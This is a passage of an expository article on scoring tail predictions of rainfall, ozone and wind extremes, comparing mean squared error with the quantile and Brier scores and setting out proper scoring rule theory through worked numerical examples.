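# Scoring tail predictions: the quantile score and the Brier score for threshold exceedances compared with mean squared error

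## What a tail prediction is and how it can be scored

A tail prediction is a forecast of how likely unusually large values are and how large they will be. The "tail" is the thin end of a probability distribution, where the rare outcomes lie. Engineers use tail predictions to choose the height of a dike, and regulators use them to judge whether a city will breach an air-quality limit. Tail predictions are harder to score than ordinary ones because the events that matter are rare, and a model that does well on typical days can still be far off on extreme ones.

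The question of how to score tail predictions usually comes up when a statistician compares models. The statistician fits two or more models to records from some places, uses each to predict withheld records from other places, and must then decide which model predicted the extremes better.

Wang and Shaby (2026), in *Spatial Extremes on Domains with Physical Barriers*, compared three models of heavy rain on New Zealand's South Island, and which model did best depended on the measure. In their own model, the mountains weaken the link between extremes on opposite sides; the two earlier models have no mountain barrier. From a reconstruction of past weather, they took the rainfall on the wettest day of each January-to-April season from 1950 to 2026 at 309 locations. They withheld 33 of these locations in two blocks, one on each side of the Southern Alps. The likelihood of the withheld data (roughly,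 how probable each model made that rainfall) was higher under both earlier models. A score that gives more weight to heavy rainfall, where smaller is better, was 0.879 for the new model and 0.867 and 0.879 for the others, differences within sampling error. On a criterion computed from the training data, the new model was level with one earlier model and clearly ahead of the other.

Ozone raises the same problem. In *Extreme Value Analysis for Evaluating Ozone Control Strategies*, Reich, Cooley and colleagues (2013) fitted models to one summer of readings from 307 monitors in the southeastern United States. Two of their models, one with a normal upper tail and one with a tail from extreme value theory, gave average yearly maximums that differed by 3 to 5 parts per billion in many locations. That difference matters to a regulator whose limit was 75. But the test data were a random half of all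 the readings, so the data used to fit the models included other readings from the same monitor as a typical test reading. This is easier than predicting ozone at a new place. For floods, *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) reports the harder test at 480 river gauges, each predicted by a model trained without its data.

### Distributions, quantiles and return levels

To predict a tail, a model has to produce a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every range of outcomes, rather than a single number. The distribution function F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. The exceedance probability of a threshold z is the probability that the outcome is larger, 1 − F(z). The quantile at level α is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. For example, if the forecast for a station's rainfall tomorrow has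 F(30) = 0.95, with rainfall in millimetres, the probability of more than 30 mm is 0.05 and the quantile at level 0.95 is 30 mm. Both describe the same point on F. The exceedance probability is useful to someone who starts from an amount, and the quantile to someone who starts from a probability.

Engineers describe high quantiles as return levels. If the outcome is the largest value of a year, the T-year return level is its quantile at level 1 − 1/T. The 100-year flood is the level that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 0.01. The name is misleading because, if the years are independent and the climate stays the same, the chance of at least one such flood in a given century is about 63 percent. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (Davison, Padoan and Ribatet, 2012), a review of models for extremes that occur over a region, gives the example of the Dutch Delta Commission.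 The Commission set risk levels corresponding to the 10,000-year return level for sea flooding in North and South Holland and the 1,250-year return level for river flooding. These are the quantiles at levels 0.9999 and 0.9992.

Some events called "extreme" are fairly common. *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on a model that forecasts river flow, uses flood thresholds with return periods from 1.5 to 20 years. The 1.5-year threshold is the 1/3 quantile of the yearly maxima, so the river exceeds it in two years out of three on average.

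### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

Statisticians can select extreme data by keeping the largest value from each block of time, usually a year, which gives block maxima, or by keeping every value above some high threshold, which gives threshold exceedances. Fifty years of daily rainfall, about 18,000 values, yield 50 yearly maxima or about 365 exceedances of the 0.98 quantile.

Modeling yearly maxima wastes data. Cooley and Sain (2012), in *Discussion of "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"*, called it less than ideal to model them across several sites, and added that scientists in other fields can be uncomfortable with data that combine events from different days. Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012), in *Rejoinder to "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"*, agreed that an analysis of maxima fails to use all the available data. Using a threshold instead requires choosing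 one. A low threshold includes ordinary values that the theory does not cover, and a high one leaves few data. Reich and colleagues had their model estimate the threshold, which fell between the 0.80 and 0.95 quantiles depending on the ozone level predicted by an air-quality simulation.

Each kind of data has its own distribution. For block maxima it is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), the only family to which suitably rescaled maxima can settle down as the blocks grow. It has a location, a scale and a shape parameter, the last written ξ. For the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold it is the generalized Pareto distribution, under which the probability of an excess larger than x is approximately

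(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with σ the scale. The shape ξ is the same parameter in both distributions, and it controls the tail. If ξ is negative, the outcome has a finite upper bound. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential, e^(−x/σ). If ξ is positive, there is no bound and the probabilities fall off slowly. Take σ = 10 and ask for the chance that an excess is larger than 50. With ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because 50 is exactly the bound. With ξ = 0 it is 0.0067, and with ξ = 0.2 it is 0.031.

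Return levels are just as sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. For yearly maximum rainfall with a GEV location of 60 mm and scale of 15 mm, the 100-year level is 105 mm at ξ = −0.2, 129 mm at ξ = 0 and 173 mm at ξ = 0.2. Davison and colleagues warn of this sensitivity and call relying on extreme value theory beyond the observed data an "act of faith". The shape tends to be positive for rainfall. In *A hierarchical max-stable spatial model for extreme precipitation* (2013), Reich and Shaby fitted their model to climate-model output for the eastern United States and found mostly positive shapes. The median yearly maximum was high across the southeast, but the 0.95 quantile was largest in Florida because the shape was largest there.

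A GEV distribution also has a finite mean only if its shape ξ is below 1, and a finite variance only if ξ is below 1/2. Wang and Shaby let the shape range from −0.5 to 1 in their rainfall model, so the variance can be infinite.

### The 2012 recommendation

The review by Davison, Padoan and Ribatet compared models on summer maximum rainfall at 51 Swiss stations, holding back 16 of them for checking. In a two-page comment printed with it, *Discussion of "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"*, Shaby and Reich (2012) praised the checks but objected that the review had not dealt with prediction at unobserved sites. Even with such predictions, they added, judging a model's skill on extremes takes some care. They called traditional metrics such as mean squared prediction error clearly "unsatisfying for block-maximum data" and recommended instead the quantile score and the Brier score for threshold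 exceedances, because these are "specifically tailored to evaluate the tail of the predictive distribution" and so seem more appropriate. For the discussion and justification of both scores, they referred to Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

Shaby and Reich write "clearly" but offer no derivation, example or data to show squared error failing. Their complaint is sound, because squared error judges only a central value of the forecast, but they don't give this reason. The work they cite first circulated as a technical report, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). It is about scoring rules, which are functions that turn a predictive distribution and the observed outcome into one number, and in particular proper scoring rules, under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

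The three measures compare different things with the observation:

- Mean squared error compares one predicted number, usually the mean of the predictive distribution, with the observed value.
- The Brier score compares the forecast probability of exceeding a chosen threshold with 1 if the outcome exceeded it and 0 if it did not.
- The quantile score compares a forecast quantile with the observed value, and at a high level it charges far more for an outcome above the quantile than for one equally far below.

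In the recommendation, "threshold exceedances" means the events that the Brier score judges, and such an event can be "this year's maximum is above 100 mm". The score can therefore be used on block maxima, which is the case Shaby and Reich had in mind. The phrase "specifically tailored" is slightly too strong, because a Brier score with a threshold near the median, or a quantile score at level 0.5, evaluates the middle of the distribution. These become tail scores when the user picks a high threshold or a high level, and that choice needs its own justification.

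In their rejoinder, the reviewers, Davison and colleagues, "entirely agree" that a Gaussian view is seldom helpful for extremes, where moments (means, variances and the like) are of doubtful use. They prefer scale-invariant quantities such as the Brier score. This is part of the missing argument, but only one of the two recommended scores is scale-invariant. Converting rainfall from millimetres to inches leaves the Brier score unchanged if the threshold is converted too, but divides the quantile score by 25.4, because the quantile score is in the units of the data.

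Later studies use the quantile score and the Brier score along with other measures. *Post-processing of wind gusts from COSMO-REA6* (2025) uses both at 109 locations, and pools the Brier results because a single station records too few high gusts. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) studies yearly rainfall maxima on the western Gulf Coast. It applies the quantile score and two scores for whole distributions to withheld years, with a separate check at withheld stations. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the Brier score and the mean squared error of the average forecast.

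### A worked example

A forecast can have a good centre and a poor tail. Suppose the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, so that the probability of exceeding z is e^(−z/10), and the forecast is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 10. Both distributions have mean 10 and variance 100, so comparing their means and variances would show no difference between them.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, truth | Chance of exceeding it, rival |
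|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.0014 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.00003 |

At 20, the rival slightly overstates the danger. The two curves cross between 22 and 23, and above that the rival understates the danger by a growing factor, which reaches about 200 at 50. If the outcomes were yearly maxima, a value above 50 would actually occur about once in 148 years, but under the rival it would occur once in more than 30,000 years.

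The quantiles show the same pattern in the units of the outcome. The 0.90 quantile is 23.0 under the true distribution and 22.8 under the rival, a difference that no realistic data set would reveal. The 0.99 quantiles are 46.1 and 33.3, and the 0.999 quantiles are 69.1 and 40.9. The rival would pass a test at the 0.90 quantile, but a builder who relied on its 0.999 quantile would build far too low.

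The rival is also wrong about how far outcomes go past a threshold. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) splits a tail forecast into occurrence, the chance that the outcome exceeds a threshold t, and severity, the distribution of the excess when it does. The probability of exceeding t + x is the chance of exceeding t times the chance, once t is exceeded, of exceeding it by more than x. In the example, the true excess over 50 averages 10, as it does over any positive threshold, because the exponential is the generalized Pareto distribution with shape zero and has the same scale above every threshold. Under the rival, the average excess over 50 is only about 2.3. A forecaster could correct one error without the other. For example, multiplying the rival's probabilities above 50 by 200 would make the frequency about right but leave the typical extreme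 much too small.

The rival forecast also gives a probability of 0.16 to values below zero, which the true outcome never takes. This is absurd for rainfall, and a score that covers the whole distribution would penalize it, but it doesn't affect the upper tail. The Brier score for exceeding 50 depends on the forecast only through F(50), and the quantile score at level 0.99 only through the 0.99 quantile, so moving all the probability below zero to zero itself would change neither score.

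## What mean squared error measures and what it misses

Mean squared error also uses only one number from a forecast, usually the mean, which gives little information about the tail. It is the average of the squared differences between the point forecast m and the outcome y. Researchers use it more than any other measure. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found it in 58 of the 63 papers that reported average forecast scores in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*.

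### What the expected score depends on

Let the outcome Y have mean μ, and write Y − m as (Y − μ) + (μ − m). Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(μ − m)(Y − μ), whose expected value is zero. What remains is

E(Y − m)² = Var(Y) + (m − μ)².

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the second term, (m − μ)², is zero only when m = μ, so squared error is consistent for the mean. In the running example, where the outcome is exponential with mean 10, a forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of 100, a forecast of 15 has 125, and a forecast of the median, 6.9, has 109.

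Other scoring functions are also consistent for the mean. Savage proved in 1971, in a theorem Gneiting restates, that all such functions have the form φ(y) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(y − m), where φ is convex. Squared error is the case φ(t) = t². Except for constant multiples of squared error, all the others penalize errors of the same size differently depending on their direction or where they fall on the scale.

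To score a whole predictive distribution by squared error, the statistician computes its mean and discards the rest. The resulting scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because many forecasts tie with the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery obtain it as the limiting case of a family they call the energy score. For a single outcome, with the sign turned so that smaller is better, the energy score is

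E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. For β between 0 and 2 the score is strictly proper among forecasts for which these expectations are finite. At β = 2 the first term is the squared distance from the forecast's mean to y plus the forecast's variance, and the second term is exactly that variance. The two variances cancel, and only the squared error of the mean is left.

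So a false forecast never has a lower expected squared error than the true one, but squared error cannot distinguish between forecasts with the same mean. In the running example, the true exponential forecast and the normal forecast both have an expected score of exactly 100. They also tie on every data set, because both have a mean of 10 in every case. A forecast that the outcome will certainly be 10 ties with them too.

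Mean squared error can even rank a forecast with a much better tail below one with a worse tail. An exponential forecast with mean 11 has an expected squared error of 101, so it ranks behind the normal forecast. Yet the true probability of exceeding 50 is 0.0067, and the exponential forecast gives 0.011 while the normal forecast gives 0.00003.

The tail affects the mean only slightly. If a forecaster takes the true exponential distribution and moves all the probability above 50 down to 50, so that the forecast rules out anything larger, the mean falls from 10 to 9.93 and the expected squared error rises from 100 to 100.0045. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 350,000 independent outcomes. Shaby and Reich leave out this argument.

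### Heavy tails and outliers

Davison and colleagues raised separate doubts about moments. The expected squared error is finite only if the variance is finite, which requires a shape ξ below 1/2 under either extreme value distribution. The standard error of an average squared error involves the fourth moment, so it is finite only if ξ is below 1/4.

When ξ is 1/2 or more, the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, including the correct one. For this reason, Gneiting calls squared error strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite second moment. If only the mean has to be finite, squared error is still consistent, but possibly only because every forecast has the same infinite expected error. The difference between the squared errors of two forecasts a and b is (b − a)(2y − a − b), where y is the outcome. This is linear in y, so its expected value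 is finite whenever the mean of y is. Its variance is still infinite, though, so the usual tests for a difference in average score do not apply.

For rainfall, infinite variance is unlikely. In *A hierarchical Bayesian non-asymptotic extreme value model for spatial data*, Stolf and Canale (2022) based their prior for the shape parameter on studies of rainfall records around the world. The prior is centred at 0.114 with a standard deviation of 0.125. If it is normal, the probability of a shape above 1/2 is about 0.001, and the probability of a shape above 1/4 is about 0.14.

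Practical problems start well below 1/2, because a few outcomes account for most of the penalty. The table shows the share of expected squared error that comes from the highest 1 percent of outcomes when the forecast is the true mean.

| Distribution of the outcome | Share from the top 1 percent |
|---|---|
| Normal | 7% |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0 (exponential) | 22% |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 41% |
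| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.4 | 75% |

A test set of 100 outcomes contains, on average, one value from the top 1 percent of the distribution. The average score depends heavily on whether the set contains none, one or three of these values.

A single value can also reverse the ranking of two models by mean squared error. Suppose a station's yearly maximum rainfall, in millimetres, was 42, 45, 47, 48, 50, 51, 53, 55 and 59 in nine ordinary years and 150 in a tenth. Model A predicts a mean of 50 every year, and model B predicts 60. Over the nine ordinary years, the mean squared error is 24 for A and 124 for B. The tenth year adds 10,000 to A's total squared error and 8,100 to B's, which brings the ten-year averages to 1,022 for A and 922 for B. B would have the lower mean squared error for any tenth value above 100.

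B rightly has the lower mean squared error, since the mean of the ten values is 60. But if the storm had come a year after the test period, A would have had the lower error. Neither result measures how likely 150 mm is.

A statistician can limit the influence of outliers with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. With a changeover at 20 mm, the average loss in the example is 191 for A and 216 for B, so A is ahead again. But the Huber loss also changes the target. Robert Taggart of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology shows in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) that it is consistent for the "Huber mean", a compromise between the mean and the median. For skewed outcomes like rainfall, this target is usually further from the upper tail than the mean is.

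### Quantiles and variances

Averaging the squared distance between each model's 0.99 quantile and the observations favours, in expectation, the model whose quantile is closest to the mean. In the running example, the true 0.99 quantile, 46.1, has an expected penalty of 1,400, and the rival's, 33.3, has 641. A forecaster who gave the mean, 10, as the 0.99 quantile would have the lowest possible expected penalty, 100. Ziegel (2013) makes the general point in *Coherence and elicitability* that a scoring function that is not consistent for the target can rank skilful forecasts below an ignorant forecast of no change.

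The same mismatch can arise when nobody has defined what a forecast should predict. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's wind forecasts had this problem for many years, according to Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*. The automated system predicted the median sustained wind at each time, while the meteorologists, who needed figures for warnings, predicted something nearer the hour's peak. Any single score was bound to favour the forecast whose target matched the observations. The Bureau eventually defined two forecasts, one for the expected wind on the hour and one for the expected peak around that time.

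A second misuse is to add the predictive variance to the squared error. The predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians have used to compare Bayesian models since the 1990s, is

Σ (μᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ σᵢ²,

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance that the model predicts for case i. The idea is attractive, because it seems to charge a model both for missing and for being vague. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper. The squared-error term depends only on the mean, so nothing is gained by stating the right variance, and a forecaster always gains by stating a smaller one. In the running example the true distribution has an expected score of 100 + 100 = 200. A normal forecast with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 scores 101, and a forecast of exactly 10 with no uncertainty scores 100, the best possible.

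The criterion is particularly bad for extremes because it penalizes a model for all of its variance. If the true tail has ξ = 0.4, the true model has a large variance and is penalized much more than a model that wrongly assumes a thin tail. If ξ is 1/2 or more, as Wang and Shaby's rainfall model allows, the true model's variance is infinite, and so is its score.

Averaging the squared error over the whole predictive distribution gives the same criterion, although it looks more thorough. The average of (X − y)² over draws X from the forecast equals (μ − y)² + σ².

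No scoring function is strictly consistent for the variance alone, but *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) shows how to score the variance together with the mean, using the means of Y and Y². One could add the squared errors for these two means. This would not help in the running example, where the two forecasts have the same mean and variance. Squaring errors in Y² also brings back the fourth moment.

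### Fractional squared error

Some researchers who study block maxima sort the observations before comparing them with quantiles. Stolf and Canale do this when they use the fractional squared error to compare three models of yearly maximum rainfall.

1. Sort the M yearly maxima in the test set and assign the value of rank r, counting from the smallest, the level r/(M + 1). With 100 years the largest value gets the level 100/101, a return period of 101 years.
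2. Keep the maxima with a return period above two years, which is about half of them.
3. For each of these, take the model's quantile at the assigned level, subtract the observed maximum, divide by the observed maximum, and square the result. A Bayesian model supplies thousands of versions of this quantile, one for each draw from the posterior distribution of its parameters. Average the squares over the draws and take the square root.
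4. Average over the maxima that were kept.

Comparing each quantile with a value of about the right size is much better than comparing one high quantile with every observation, but it depends on several assumptions.

Computing mean squared error between ranked observations and model quantiles assumes that an observation's rank determines its return period, which is reasonable in the middle of the sample but poor at the top. The largest of 100 independent yearly maxima has a true return period between 34 and 1,950 years with probability 0.9. In the running example, the 101-year level is 46, and the largest of 100 values falls between 35 and 76 with the same probability. A model with exactly the right quantile can therefore miss the largest observation badly.

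It also assumes a steady climate. Stolf and Canale fitted their models to the first 20 years of records from North Carolina stations, each with more than 73 years of data, and tested them on the remaining years. Their model predicted the maxima less well at Wilson, one of two stations they withheld completely, which they attribute to three very high values from a tropical storm in 1960 and hurricanes in 1999 and 2016.

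Dividing by the observed maximum reduces the influence of outliers, but it also changes which forecast scores best. A 30 mm miss counts 0.6 when the observation is 50 mm and 0.2 when it is 150 mm. If the model gives one quantile instead of thousands of draws, the steps above reduce to the absolute percentage error, |q − y|/y, despite the word "squared" in the name. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under that measure is the median of y after weighting each value by 1/y, which is lower than the ordinary median. However, the largest observation tends to lie above the level that its rank assigns to it, which raises the best forecast. In the running example the two effects nearly cancel, and the best forecast for the largest of 100 maxima is about 47, against a true quantile of 46. There is no reason to expect them to cancel in general.

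Averaging over posterior draws is the most serious problem because it penalizes spread, much as the predictive model choice criterion does. Suppose the observed maximum is 100 mm. If every draw of model A's quantile is 90, its error is 0.10. If model B's draws centre on 100 with a standard deviation of 12, its error is 0.12, so B scores worse although it is centred on the right value. This seems to have affected Stolf and Canale's simulations, which covered 27 sites under three scenarios. Their model had the lowest fractional squared error every time, although an earlier, non-spatial model had the smallest bias in two of the three scenarios. Their model also consistently had the narrowest 90 percent credible intervals, and they conclude that variability affected the measure more than bias did. Narrow intervals are good only if they contain the true value as often as they should, and the fractional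 squared error doesn't test that.

### Where squared error is the right measure

Some decisions depend on the mean. An insurer setting aside money for expected claims needs an accurate estimate of the average, and so does a utility planning around average inflow to a reservoir. Squared error is the natural choice for them, and replacing it with another familiar measure can do harm.

Gneiting illustrates this with a simulated asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Their mean squared errors are 5.07, 22.73 and 7.61, so the statistician ranks first. Under the mean absolute error, the pessimist narrowly wins with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because that measure is consistent for the median, which here is less than half the mean.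 Under the relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, the optimist wins.

Squared error is also sound in a simulation where the statistician knows the true quantile, because it compares the estimate with a fixed number instead of a random outcome. In the running example, the rival's 0.99 quantile is 12.8 too low, so its squared error is 164, while the true quantile's is zero. Averaged over many simulated data sets, the squared error is the sum of the estimate's squared bias and its variance. This comparison isn't possible with real data, because the true quantile is unknown.

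The Brier score, one of the two scores that Shaby and Reich recommended, is itself a squared error. The probability of exceeding a threshold is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the outcome exceeds the threshold and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the observed value of that variable. Because the variable is always 0 or 1, its variance is at most 1/4 and no single observation can dominate the average score.

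### Squared error with a weight on high thresholds

Forecasts that give a single number per case, such as tomorrow's expected temperature, can also be tested with an emphasis on extremes. The obvious method, applying squared error only to the days that turned out extreme, makes the score inconsistent. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that this method is bound to discredit skilful forecasts when outcomes are hard to predict. A weather model trained on squared error has this problem when researchers evaluate it only on record-breaking events. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found a way to emphasise extremes while keeping the score consistent.

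His construction starts by taking squared error apart. Suppose an investor can pay θ now for an unknown return y, and does so whenever the forecast x is above θ. The investor makes the wrong choice exactly when θ lies between x and y, and the loss compared with the right choice is |y − θ|. Adding up 2|y − θ| over every θ between x and y gives (x − y)². Squared error is therefore the total regret over all possible thresholds, with equal weight on each. To emphasise high values, Taggart keeps only the thresholds at or above some level a. The result is

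(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where the subscript + means that a negative number counts as zero. The table shows it at work with a = 20.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Part from thresholds of 20 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 40 | 225 | 225 |
| 15 | 30 | 225 | 100 |
| 30 | 15 | 225 | 200 |

There is no penalty if the forecast and the outcome are both below 20, and the penalty is the full squared error if both are above it. The missed extreme in the third row and the false alarm in the fourth fall between these two cases. The penalty for the false alarm is twice as large, although the errors are the same size, because an investor who buys at a price between 20 and 30 and gets back 15 loses more on average than one who passes up a return of 30 at such a price.

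The weighted score has Savage's form, with φ(t) equal to (t − a)² above a and zero below, so it is consistent for the mean, and a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating. The part from thresholds below a is also consistent, and the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error. Taggart also allows the weight to change gradually instead of switching abruptly at a.

The first test of the method used 10,000 synthetic cases. System A had small errors for outcomes below 10 and large ones above, while system B's errors had the same spread for all outcomes. Their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, a difference well within sampling error. Thresholds of 10 and above contributed 3.53 to A's error and 1.36 to B's, while lower thresholds contributed 0.61 and 2.65. These two clear differences offset each other, so the overall scores did not show them.

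Taggart then applied the weighting to two years of real daily rainfall forecasts for Sydney, with the weight rising from zero at 35.8 mm to full at 42.2 mm. When he scored forecasts of the mean, one of the Bureau's two systems did better on heavy rain one and two days ahead. The evidence is thin because Sydney gets more than 42.2 mm on about six days a year, or about a dozen days in a typical two-year period.

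*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) summarises a 2024 Bureau of Meteorology comparison of temperature forecasts from meteorologists and automated guidance. Mean squared error showed no significant difference between them, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better. An agency that looked only at mean squared error might have concluded that the meteorologists added nothing.

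Taggart's *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* shows that the choice of weight can change which forecast scores better. It compares one-day-ahead forecasts of Sydney's daily maximum temperature from July 2018 to June 2020. Under the ordinary Huber loss, the meteorologists beat the automated system (p < 0.001). Under another loss that is consistent for the same Huber mean, the automated system had the better average, though not significantly (p = 0.33). The second loss weights each threshold θ by e^(2θ), so every extra degree multiplies the weight by about 7.4, and a handful of the hottest days must have decided the outcome. An evaluator who tries several weights can probably find one that gives a clear winner and report only that result, so evaluators should fix the weight in advance, based on the thresholds that matter to the people who use the forecasts.

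Weighted squared error still scores only the forecast mean, so it cannot distinguish forecasts that have the same mean but different tails. In the running example, with a = 20, both forecasts have a mean of 10 every time and an expected weighted penalty of 27.1. Weighting works for daily weather because the forecast mean changes from day to day and sometimes reaches the extreme range. If two models give the same mean yearly maximum at a station but different 100-year levels, they will get the same score under every weight.

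## What Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper proves about scoring rules

A score that uses more of a forecast than its mean can distinguish two forecasts with the same mean and different tails. But it can give a false forecast a better expected score than the true one, as the predictive model choice criterion does. In their 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, which Shaby and Reich cited, Gneiting and Raftery explain which scores never do this.

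### Proper and strictly proper scores

Write S(P, y) for the penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the expected penalty when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The scoring rule S is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for all distributions P and Q under consideration. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality. Most recent work uses penalties, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

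It is easy to invent a score without this property. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that the outcome will exceed a threshold, and the penalty is the distance |p − y|, where y is 1 if the outcome exceeds the threshold and 0 if not. This looks fair. But if the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which grows with p whenever q is below one half. For any event that is less likely than not, which includes every tail event, the forecaster does best to report zero. In the running example the true chance of exceeding 50 is 0.0067. The true forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0134, a forecast of zero has 0.0067, and the normal forecast, whose probability is about 200 times too small, has 0.0068. The Brier score squares the distance instead. Its expected value is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest at p = q.

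Propriety matters even for statistical models, which have no motive to misreport, because a statistician who compares or tunes them with an improper score can end up preferring a false model to the true one. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007), a paper on weather forecasts, argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the forecaster.

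Propriety is only a minimum requirement. It concerns the expected score, so a false forecast can score best by luck on a limited test set. A proper score can also be useless for tails. For example, the zero-one score is 1 if the outcome the forecast rated most likely did not happen, and 0 if it did. It is proper, but it gives every probability below one half the same penalty, so forecasts of 0.0067, 0.00003 and 0.4 for exceeding 50 all get the same score.

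Whether a score is strictly proper depends on the set of candidate distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that squared error of the mean is strictly proper if the candidates differ only by a shift, because the mean then determines the whole distribution, including the tail. Models of extremes usually differ in spread and shape as well, so they don't meet this condition.

### The characterization theorem

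The paper's central theorem describes all proper scores. It is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event, using a graph with the event's true probability q on the horizontal axis and the expected penalty on the vertical axis. For a fixed report p, the expected penalty is (1 − q)S(p, 0) + qS(p, 1), which is a straight line in q. The line runs from the penalty for "no" at q = 0 to the penalty for "yes" at q = 1.

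For each report p, the expected Brier score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability q. The line for a report of 0.2 rises from 0.04 to 0.64, the line for 0.5 is flat at 0.25, and the line for 0.8 falls from 0.64 to 0.04. The lower edge of all these lines is the curve q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 high in the middle. The line for report p is tangent to this curve at q = p and lies above it everywhere else, by (p − q)². A forecaster who knows q wants the lowest line at that point, which is the line for a report of q.

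The construction also works in reverse. Take any dome-shaped (concave) curve H, draw its tangent at p, and read off the heights of the tangent at the two ends. These are the penalties of a proper score:

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p) and S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p).

The curve q(1 − q) gives the Brier score. The curve −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) gives the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. A curve made of two straight lines that meet in a peak at one half gives the zero-one score. All reports below one half have the left line as their tangent, so they receive the same penalty for a given outcome.

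A scoring rule can reward misreporting even when a truthful forecaster's expected penalty is a concave function of the true probability q. Under the penalty |p − y|, where p is the reported probability and y is the outcome (0 or 1), a truthful forecaster's expected penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is concave. But the straight line that gives the expected penalty for a fixed report p crosses this curve at q = p instead of being tangent to it, so some false reports have a lower expected penalty than the truth. When q is 0.3, for example, reporting 0.2 gives an expected penalty of 0.38, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.42.

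For other kinds of outcome, such as rainfall amounts, a whole distribution takes the place of the probability q, and the picture stays the same. In the penalty form that Waghmare and Ziegel use, the theorem says that a regular scoring rule is proper exactly when

S(P, y) = H(P) + h(y) − E h(Y),

where H is a concave function of the forecast distribution, h is the slope of a tangent to H at P, and Y follows P. The rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, meaning that it has no straight stretches. "Regular" is a technical condition, which requires the true forecast to have a finite expected penalty but lets a false forecast have an infinite one. Gneiting and Raftery count rewards, so their version has a convex function with tangents below it.

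The proof has two directions.

1. Suppose S has this form. The expected penalty for reporting P when the truth is Q is then the height at Q of the tangent drawn at P. A tangent to a concave function never lies below the function, so this height is at least H(Q), which is the expected penalty for reporting Q. The score is therefore proper.
2. Suppose S is proper. Define H(Q) as S(Q, Q), the expected penalty for reporting the truth. Because S is proper, this is the smallest value of S(P, Q) over all reports P. For a fixed P, S(P, Q) is linear in Q, and the smallest of a family of linear functions is concave. The linear function belonging to P equals H at P and is never below it elsewhere, so it is a tangent to H at P.

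If the forecast P has the same expected score as the true distribution Q, the tangent to H at P also touches H at Q. H must then be linear between P and Q, which is impossible if H is strictly concave.

This also explains the ties under squared error. The true forecast's expected squared error is its variance, so H is the variance. If two distributions have the same mean, the variance of any mixture of them is the weighted average of their variances. The exponential and normal forecasts in the running example have the same mean, so H is linear between them, and their expected squared errors are equal whatever the true distribution is.

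McCarthy characterized the proper scores for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage gave a similar account in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result to densities. Gneiting and Raftery's version covers any kind of outcome, and its proof takes one paragraph. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) later made rigorous their slightly informal claim that every convex function of the probabilities of finitely many outcomes produces proper scores. Different convex functions give different proper scores, and Gneiting and Raftery's theorem does not rank them.

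### Plausible scores that fail

Gneiting and Raftery show that the "linear score" is improper. This score is the density that a forecast assigned to the value that occurred, so a forecast does well if it concentrated probability around the outcome.

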